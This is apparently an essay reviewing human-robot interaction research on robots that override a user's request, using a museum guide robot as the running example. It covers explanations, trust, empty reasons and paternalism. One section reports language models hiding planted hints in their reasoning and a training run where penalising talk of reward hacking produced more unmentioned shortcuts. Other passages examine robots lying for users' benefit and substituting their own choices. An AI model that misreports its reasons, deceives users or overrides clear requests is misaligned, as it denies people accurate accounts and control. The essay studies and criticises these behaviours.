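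Pepper said it needed information for its next task. This explains why it entered the person's space, but not why its task mattered more than that space. The explanation "I opened Surrealism because our curators rate it highly" has the same weakness. The preprint on moral disagreement found a justification more effective than a plain explanation. A justification might have helped Pepper, but it is hard to think of a value that requires interrupting someone's puzzle without asking.

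### Replacing a request the robot cannot carry out

Explanations did much better in an experiment where the robot had run into an obstacle and found an alternative. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) gave each of 162 online participants one of six short stories about a household robot. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Someone else in the household has told it to keep the counter clear because it is being painted, so the robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table.

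Each participant read four versions of the same story in random order. In one, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it carried out the substitute and explained itself in more or less detail. The shortest explanation named only the type of problem, such as a conflict with an existing rule. The next gave the specific reason for the problem, and the fullest also said why the robot had chosen the substitute. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction and described in their own words whether the robot's action was appropriate and its explanation helpful. The researchers sorted these answers as follows.

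| What the robot did and explained | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing, explained nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Substitute, with the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Substitute, with the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Substitute, with the reasons for the problem and the substitute | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Approval of the substitute rose by 29 percentage points between the second and last rows, when the robot explained more. Trust and satisfaction were also significantly higher when it gave specific reasons than when it mentioned only the type of problem. People wrote that the reasons showed them the robot had acted deliberately and had not malfunctioned. One person who was told only that the request conflicted with a rule wanted to know which rule, and why.

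These figures probably overstate what an explanation would achieve in a home. Everyone saw all four versions of one story, so the poorer explanations seemed worse next to the fuller ones, and participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. Some participants called the explanation helpful even in the version that had none, so not everyone was reading closely. The experiment shows that more explanation is better than less, but not how much people disliked an unexplained substitute, because no version had the robot carry out the substitute without explaining it.

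The quality of the substitute also mattered a great deal. Across the three versions with a substitute, 11% of participants who read about the groceries thought the substitute was inappropriate, but 65% objected when the robot could not walk the dogs and let them out the back door instead. They worried about burglars and about the dogs getting lost. In another story, the robot had no access to the garden, so it filled the dining-room vase with flowers from the living room, and 51.9% objected. One participant pointed out that someone would now have to pick more flowers for the living room.

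One story comes closer to the museum robot's guesswork. A user asks the robot to clean the kitchen table, but someone else is using it. The robot cleans the counter instead, because the user usually does that before dinner. In this case, 37% of participants objected. Some found the behaviour creepy, and one asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?" The robot's explanation had revealed that it was observing the user's habits. A fuller explanation can therefore raise a new objection while answering the first one.

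Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to meet a physical robot, assigning eight to each of three kinds of risk: safety, privacy and extra trouble for the user. This time, the robot carried out a substitute without explaining it in one version and with an explanation in another, but the researchers interviewed people instead of collecting ratings. Seven of the eight people in the safety group considered the risks severe, and five thought the robot should not attempt a substitute in such cases. One said, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens," a wish that a good explanation of why the robot had opened the door would not have changed.

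In all these stories, either something prevented the robot from doing exactly what the user wanted or the request was too vague to follow literally. Participants often blamed the circumstances, or even the user, for the robot's departure from the request. The museum robot could have opened the Cubism tour, so people may not be as sympathetic to it.

### Disobedience that pays

In four online experiments, Woźniak and colleagues studied robots that disobeyed when they could have obeyed. A player picked a box worth a certain number of points, and a robot avatar went to collect it. Some robots could take a different box instead. A helpful robot did this to get the player a better result, while another disobeyed but brought the same number of points. The researchers then measured trust with a trust game, in which players decide how far to rely on a partner, instead of just asking players for their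 opinion.

Players generally trusted the helpful robot more than the one whose disobedience gained them nothing. The exception was a robot that was supposed to protect them from losses but did so unreliably. Disobedience therefore need not damage trust if people can see that it benefits them. Players could see this by comparing points, but a museum visitor has no score for the tour she missed, which is one reason she needs an explanation.

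How much control people would feel they had was harder to predict. In the first two experiments, which also included an obedient robot and one that acted at random, players felt more in control with the robot that disobeyed for the same number of points than with the helpful one. In the last two, without the obedient and random robots, the result was reversed. People seem to judge their control partly by comparing a robot with others they have used. A visitor who has just used an ordinary audio guide might therefore mind the museum robot's initiative more than someone who has never had a guide.

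Woźniak and colleagues conclude that trust was unrelated to perceived control. Their *Supplementary Materials S3* (2026) supports this for the helpful robots, where the six correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.26 and none was statistically significant. For the robot that disobeyed without improving the result, however, players who felt less in control also trusted it less in two of the four experiments, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.36. The samples were small, at about 40 players each, judging by the published statistics. But it would make sense for people to hold a loss of control against the robot only when they gain nothing from it.

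People split into two groups over how cooperative the helpful robot was, and also over how much they felt that they and the robot were acting together. Apparently, some players saw the robot as a good teammate, while others thought it was getting its own way. An average score would describe neither group well, so designers who looked only at the average could miss the people who objected.

Some of the split may have arisen because a few players read the competitiveness scale backwards. In the first experiment, players who rated the helpful robot as more competitive tended strongly to rate the random robot as less competitive, with a correlation of −0.78, and it is odd to find a random robot more cooperative than a helpful one. The correlation was much weaker in the second experiment, at −0.21, and misreading that scale would not explain the split in the feeling of acting together.

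In *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary for general readers, Woźniak also describes a follow-up study with a real humanoid robot. Operators controlled the robot remotely while it gave them different amounts of assistance. More assistance made the work more efficient but left operators feeling less responsible for the result. Together with the findings of Lyons and colleagues, this suggests that both users and onlookers shift responsibility to a robot that takes the initiative.

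### Suggestions without reasons

Many people refuse a robot's advice if they cannot see the basis for it, even when the robot has better information and asks politely. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, asked 20 people with no experience of the system to teach a robot arm to sort objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could measure by lifting the object but the users could not see. The objects were also either orange or blue, which could mislead users into thinking that colour determined the correct box.

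The robot followed users' advice at first, but after gaining some experience it began to question instructions that conflicted with what it had learned. It sent the user a message saying that it was not sure about the requested action, proposing another one and asking whether that was all right, but giving no reason.

Only eight of the 20 users accepted all the robot's suggestions and rejections of their input. Six refused more than 60% of them, and one refused them all. Some of the others turned down one or two suggestions, saw that the robot had been right and then began to accept its advice. Most users had noticed that they did not understand how to sort the objects by the time the suggestions started, so confidence in their own theory cannot fully explain the refusals.

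Users wrote that the robot should have given reasons. They also wanted to ask what it could do, such as whether it could see colours or knew how heavy the objects were. A message such as "This one is heavy, and heavy objects have gone in box 2" would have given a reason and shown that the robot knew the object was heavy. It would also have been a good example of model reconciliation, since it corrects the one belief that made the robot's suggestion look wrong.

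Koert and colleagues found that people wanted reasons, but did not test whether giving reasons would have changed their decisions. Some refusals may also have been sensible, because as the robot relied more on itself, it tried new actions that could look random, and people could not tell these trials from good advice.

The users' comments were as divided as the ratings in Woźniak's game. One wrote, "Me and the robot are a real team now." Another felt that the robot wanted "to force your opinion on me", although it had asked for permission each time. Asking first leaves the decision with the user, but the question can still feel like pressure, especially if the robot repeats it.

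### When generous help looks suspicious

An explanation can also fail because people do not believe it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied phantom costs, the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an overly generous offer. Their robot gave an unlikely explanation.

The study recruited 321 Americans and analysed the answers of 292. Each participant imagined going for a walk and meeting either a person or a Nao robot carrying a container of cookies. The stranger said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends and offered one. In half of the cases, the stranger also offered to pay the participant $2 to eat it. Participants decided whether to eat the cookie, then rated the stranger's intentions, the plausibility of the story and their trust.

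On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how plausible it was for the stranger to have just eaten cookies with friends at 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. The more plausible they found it, the fewer bad intentions they suspected, the more they trusted the stranger and the more likely they were to accept. In the main statistical model, each extra point of plausibility multiplied the odds of acceptance by 7.68. That number should not be applied to robots in general, because in the same model the effect differed between the human and the robot.

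The researchers measured plausibility but did not vary it separately, so they cannot show that a more believable reason would have reduced suspicion. Participants rated plausibility after deciding about the cookie and judging the stranger's motives, so those who had already refused may have been looking for faults in the story. People who tend to agree with statements may also have agreed both that a robot could eat cookies and that they would take one. The researchers could test the effect of plausibility by having the robot give half of the participants a believable reason, for example that a café had sent it out with free samples.

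Lebrun and colleagues distinguish a sufficient reason, which is enough to account for the offer whoever makes it, from a plausible reason, which the speaker could really have. Leftover cookies might account for a free cookie but hardly for the $2, and the story about friends is more plausible from a person than from a robot.

A museum robot needs a reason that is both plausible and sufficient. Nao could plausibly say "Our curators rate this tour highly", since the museum could easily have given it those ratings, but not "I loved this tour myself". Even so, a visitor may not think the curators' ratings are sufficient reason to override her request. Over-help probably carries the greatest risk of phantom costs, because a user who gets more than she requested may wonder what the museum wants in return. A substitute raises the same worry if the robot presents it as a treat.

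### Results by outcome

These researchers did not all measure the same thing, and success on one measure does not guarantee success on another.

| Outcome | Effect of explaining, or of explaining more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Prevented or limited a fall in two experiments, sped recovery in one, increased trust in one and had no clear effect in one | Kox and colleagues; Lyons and colleagues; Webb and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Welzel and colleagues |
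| Satisfaction | Higher when the robot gave specific reasons | Lee and colleagues |
| Understanding | People called fuller explanations more helpful, but nobody tested what they had understood | Lee and colleagues |
| Acceptance | More people approved of an imagined substitute; nobody compared real choices with and without a reason | Lee and colleagues |

The effect of an explanation on trust may depend partly on whose interests the robot was serving. The robot that took the dry riverbed was trying to get its partner to the drop zone sooner, and its explanation prevented any immediate loss of trust. The firefighting robot was helping a stranger, and its explanation worked only gradually. Pepper was pursuing its own task, and its explanation did not measurably help. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by keeping the substitute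 the same and changing only who benefits, so that the robot opens Surrealism either to spare the visitor a queue or to relieve crowding for the museum.

The evidence on satisfaction comes from people who read about a robot in somebody else's kitchen. They could judge whether the robot behaved reasonably, but the result did not affect them. Their ratings are therefore closer to behaviour satisfaction than to outcome satisfaction, and the museum experiments suggest that one can rise while the other falls.

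The researchers could have tested understanding simply by asking participants who had heard Lee's robot explain itself to predict what it would do with the next blocked request. One participant did try to generalise, and concluded that it would be enough to ask for the groceries to go in the "kitchen" and let the robot find the best place. That may be right, but the researchers did not check, and a user who overestimates the robot in this way could be surprised again.

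Acceptance matters most when a robot decides whether to offer Surrealism again, but it is the outcome with the weakest evidence. No one received a reason in Koert and colleagues' study of real decisions, and Lebrun and colleagues, who gave everyone a reason, recorded only imagined decisions. A museum could test how a reason affects real decisions by offering visitors the substitute with or without one and counting how many switched back to the tour they had asked for.

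## Reasons that persuade without being true

Counting how many visitors stay with a substitute would show whether the robot's reason persuaded them, but a false or empty reason might persuade them just as well. A museum that judged explanations only by acceptance could end up with a robot that is good only at persuading visitors.

### When a language model gives the reasons

The museum robot can explain itself faithfully fairly easily because it reads its reasons from a log it kept while choosing. A language model has no such log. If someone asks why it recommended Surrealism, it generates an answer word by word, as it does all its text, and that answer may not match what drove the recommendation.

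Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model may already be leaning towards an answer when it starts to write, even though the text resembles a log of its decision. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer.

Researchers often test for this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and an honest explanation would mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The models usually gave the hinted answer and argued for it as if they had worked it out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20% for reasoning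 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 came out in early 2025, so newer models may acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models that were not.

Models also rationalise without a planted hint, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, apparently because they were biased towards answering yes. The rate reached 13% for some commercial models, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The same two models failed to disclose planted hints most of the time, so their low rates are reassuring only about this kind of contradiction. Designers of a museum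 guide could use the same method, asking the model whether Surrealism would suit a visitor better than Cubism and then the reverse, and give its reasons very little weight if it argues for both.

An example in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to the museum case. A user asked a model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 replies, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it had overridden an explicit request.

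#### Training a model to hide its reasons

A company can make this worse by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised the model's reasoning for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

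A museum could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose it trains a robot guide on visitors' ratings of its explanations. Visitors would probably rate "I thought you would love this room" higher than "The museum wanted more people to see this room". Training would teach the robot to stop mentioning the museum's wishes, but not to stop acting on them.

#### Robots that leave everything to the model

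In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) discuss robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, both to adapt to a user and to explain the adaptation. They argue that explanations composed afterwards are less a way to hold the robot to account than "performative rationalisations", which hide the value judgements built into the model.

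One of their examples concerns neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. A model trained mostly on other people's behaviour may misread an autistic user's gaze as a sign of discomfort. The robot then backs away and says, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." This explanation may be faithful, since the robot did act on that belief, but it is wrong about the user, and its considerate wording makes it awkward to challenge.

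Doğan and colleagues recommend fitting the form of an explanation to the user, designing explanations with users, adapting first to groups and then to individuals where possible, and preferring small, carefully chosen datasets to indiscriminately large ones. These proposals are sensible, but they argue for them without testing them in an experiment. They also consider keeping personalised explanations faithful to the model an open problem, and better wording will not solve it.

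A safer design would have a rule or planning program make the choice and use the language model only to word the reasons, as Fouilhé and colleagues did with their family planner. Software could then check the wording against the log. If the language model has to make the choice itself, designers can still test its reasons by deleting an instruction to favour certain tours and having it choose again, as the museum robot could do without the curators' ratings.

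### Empty reasons

A reason can also persuade people without telling them anything. The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

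| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to small requests by habit and will accept anything phrased as a reason. When the favour was large, a reason that gave no information did not make people more likely to agree, apparently because they stopped to think.

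This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The striking result for small favours comes from two groups of 15 people, in which nine agreed without a reason and 14 agreed with an empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combined the small and large favours and found that 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The 12.5-point gap between no reason and an empty one has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. He also complains that popular accounts usually leave out the large favours.

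Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three similar studies at photocopiers, with 82, 42 and 96 people, and did not reproduce the earlier findings. People were less willing to let someone go first who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. However, Folkes did not use quite the same conditions or wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

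#### The salad nobody wanted

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A "placebic" explanation, like a placebo, has the form of the real thing but no active content. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although it was her least favorite food and she preferred to eat something else if that did not affect the result too much.

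Ten people got no explanations. Another ten got placebic ones, such as the claim that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The remaining ten got explanations of how the app apparently used those details and how certain each recommendation was.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
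| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People who had learned nothing about the algorithm were as likely to feel that they understood it as people who had received a real explanation. The salad recommendation also shows an assistant putting one of a user's goals ahead of another, and as many people accepted it with an empty reason as with a real one. With ten people in each group, though, a difference of four to none could be due to chance. The placebic text also had some content, because it said that the recommended meal would give the best result.

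Of the people who refused the salad after a real explanation, five said that its advantage over the other meals was too small to justify ignoring the mother's tastes. In the placebic group, three who refused said that they had too little information to disregard her preferences. The real explanation had helped people to weigh the trade-off and decide, even though it did not change how many accepted the salad.

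#### Satisfied but no wiser

A larger experiment found a similar gap between satisfaction and understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to work out the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the correct answer after each of ten practice cases. One group of 63 also got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another 63 got placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The other 63 got no explanations. Everyone then answered ten new cases without help.

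| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The useful explanations led to significantly better answers than the placebic ones, but people were equally satisfied with the program whichever kind it gave. Half a year is a modest benefit, and the difference in error between useful explanations and none was not quite significant (p = 0.073). But people who got useful explanations earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups.

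"I chose this tour because it is the best one for you" is also a placebic explanation. A museum that asked visitors whether they were satisfied with their guide might never notice that the guide's explanations gave them no information.

Explanations that misrepresent how a program works can also lower trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that no explanation raised people's reported trust in a program that sorted items into categories. When the program was right about 76% of the time, explanations that did not reflect how it worked lowered trust significantly, while more faithful ones did not. When it was right only 3% of the time, people distrusted it whatever explanation it gave. Unlike a museum visitor, who never sees the tour she missed, these people could see the program's mistakes.

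A true explanation can reduce people's trust in a system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who got full explanations trusted a system less than people who got none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complicated. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition program when its explanations made little sense to them. People may therefore trust a robot with sound but unfamiliar reasons less than a worse robot whose reasons sound human.

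### Explanations fitted to the listener

A robot that knows its user well can give her the facts she lacks, but it can also choose the argument most likely to persuade her. *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments from 2023 that suggest how effective this can be. In one, explanations based on common ground, such as experience the person and robot had shared, influenced people more than accurate explanations did. In the other, people's personalities affected how willing they were to accept suggestions the robot had justified.

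In the 2024 experiment, people had 30 minutes to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant without instructions. Twenty-two of them used a talking computer, and 22 sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They could ask what the machine would do next and why. Half of each group got ordinary causal explanations, and half got "partner-aware" ones, which gave reasons for one action over another and took account of the person receiving them. With the partner-aware explanations, people using the computer worked faster, while those beside the robot did not but were more inclined to follow its suggestions.

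That leaves only about 11 people for each combination of machine and explanation. The computer sessions also took place in Germany and the robot sessions in Italy, so the robot's body may not explain the difference. Following the robot was probably sensible here because it was an expert on the power plant and the participants were not, whereas a museum robot is not an expert on what a visitor wants.

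Suppose a visitor told the robot Nao last month how much she had enjoyed a Magritte. Today she asks for Cubism, but its selection rule picks the Surrealism tour because of the curators' ratings. Nao could say, "You loved the Magritte, so I opened our Surrealism tour." Both facts are true, but the "so" is false because the Magritte played no part in the choice. She would find this explanation much harder to resist than the truth about the ratings, and she would believe the robot had been thinking about her.

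*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title, and adds that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

A robot can still give different users different explanations. Model reconciliation depends on knowing what the user already believes, and a child needs different words from a curator. A reasonable rule is that the robot may leave out a reason because the user already knows it, but never because she would object to it.

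### Lying for the user's good

Model reconciliation allows the robot to tell the user only what the robot itself believes. Without that requirement, the same search would find the shortest statement, true or false, that makes the robot's plan look best. When Anna's robot went to shop B because of the queue at shop A, it could have skipped the details by falsely telling her that shop A was closed.

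A lie would also persuade users whom no honest explanation could, so deception is most tempting when the user has a good reason to disagree. If Anna had wanted the robot to give her friend at shop A a birthday card, falsely telling her "Your friend isn't working today" would have changed her mind at once.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati point out that a cooperative robot may have reason to lie even when it has good intentions and understands what people want. If it models its partner's beliefs, it may find that a false statement gets the team a better result. When they put imagined cases of human-robot teamwork to members of the public, people were fairly positive about lying for the greater good if the teammate would not find out, but much less so if the lie would come to light. The paper compares the question with the long debate over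 whether doctors may deceive patients for the patients' own benefit.

The survey does little to justify building such a robot. If a lie is acceptable only while the person deceived doesn't know about it, that person can hardly be said to accept it. Lies also affect more than the choice they were meant to excuse. Anna might tell a neighbour that shop A has closed, or stop going there herself. Once she finds out, she has reason to doubt every later explanation the robot gives, including the true ones. A brief deception might save someone's life in an emergency, but choosing a museum tour or a shop is not an emergency.

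### A good reason is not consent

Even if the robot's explanation is true, complete and fair, a visitor may still object that she asked for Cubism and the choice was hers. This is the usual complaint against paternalism, overriding someone's choice for their own good. An explanation can show that the robot had a good reason, but not that the visitor gave it permission. If she accepts the explanation afterwards, that is closer to forgiveness than to consent. Similarly, if a neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking and later explains why he needed it, you may be glad to have helped even though you never agreed to lend it.

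The best reply is that an assistant can also fail people by doing exactly what they ask. The bank chatbot in Sikes and Sreedharan's example paid a customer's rent at her request and triggered overdraft fees. A request is short and leaves out most of what the person wants. She may also be wrong about the facts, as Anna is when she sends Ben to a shop that has already shut. An assistant that ignores these omissions and mistakes does not show her much respect either.

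John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to separate these cases. Mill says that if someone is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and he can judge it, we should warn him and let him decide.

By this standard, Ben may go to the supermarket when the corner shop is shut and Anna isn't answering her phone. The bank's chatbot should warn the customer about the fees before it pays, since it has plenty of time. The museum robot's case is weak, because a visitor who asks for Cubism is not mistaken about anything important, and the robot is already talking to her.

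Cantucci and Falcone might answer that she doesn't know how good the Surrealist collection is. That may well be true, but the robot can tell her in one sentence and let her choose. A harder case is a visitor who would come to love Surrealism only by seeing it, and who would turn it down if asked. The museum can still get this visitor's consent in advance by offering a "surprise me" option. If she takes it, the robot is free to use its judgement.

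Letting people choose for themselves may also help them learn. In Matarese and colleagues' experiment, the 11 people who taught themselves to run the power plant learned more about it than those who could consult a machine. The group was small, and the purpose of the task was to learn. But a visitor whose robot always picks a better tour may never find out what she likes, and the robot may not learn it either, because it has data only on its own choices.

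The objection is stronger whenever the request is clear and harmless and the assistant can carry it out, but the reply is stronger when the request rests on a factual mistake or would defeat its own purpose, and the assistant can't check with the user in time. Explanation matters most in those latter cases, because the assistant has acted without permission and the user needs to be able to judge whether it should have.

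### Tests that acceptance cannot pass

#### Do users reject bad substitutes more often?

A useful explanation should make people more likely to accept good substitutes and less likely to accept bad ones. To test this, a museum could ask visitors beforehand to rate every period, without giving the robot their answers. For half of the visitors, the robot would then offer a substitute they had rated highly, and for the other half, one they had rated poorly. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

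| Explanation | Accept a good substitute | Accept a bad substitute | Accept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Empty | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The informative explanation widens the gap in acceptance between good and bad substitutes from 10 points to 50, while the empty one shrinks it to 4. A museum that looked only at overall acceptance would choose the empty explanation and conclude that the informative one had no effect. Sukkerd and colleagues used a version of this test when they asked people to judge plans that sometimes did not suit them. Experiments on robots that depart from a request ought to include some departures that people should refuse.

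#### Can users predict the next choice?

After hearing the explanation, the visitor could predict what the robot would do with a different request, as Shymanski and colleagues' participants did with new pension cases. These predictions are easy to check against the museum's written rule.

The test should include requests for which the true reason and the likely false ones lead to different predictions, because a false explanation can also lead to correct predictions. A visitor who believes that the Cubism tour is broken will correctly predict that she won't get it if she asks again. But she will predict wrongly if asked about another period that the curators rate poorly, since she has no reason to think that tour is broken too.

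#### Can users undo it?

Researchers could ask visitors to get their original tour back, then count how many succeed and measure how long it takes them. They should also check whether the correction still holds on the next visit.

This test doesn't depend on what the robot says about itself, so a persuasive but false explanation can't help the robot pass. A language model that misreports its reasons can still give the visitor a button that opens the Cubism tour. Some visitors won't press the button because they feel awkward or have already lost interest, so the researchers should set the task instead of just counting complaints.
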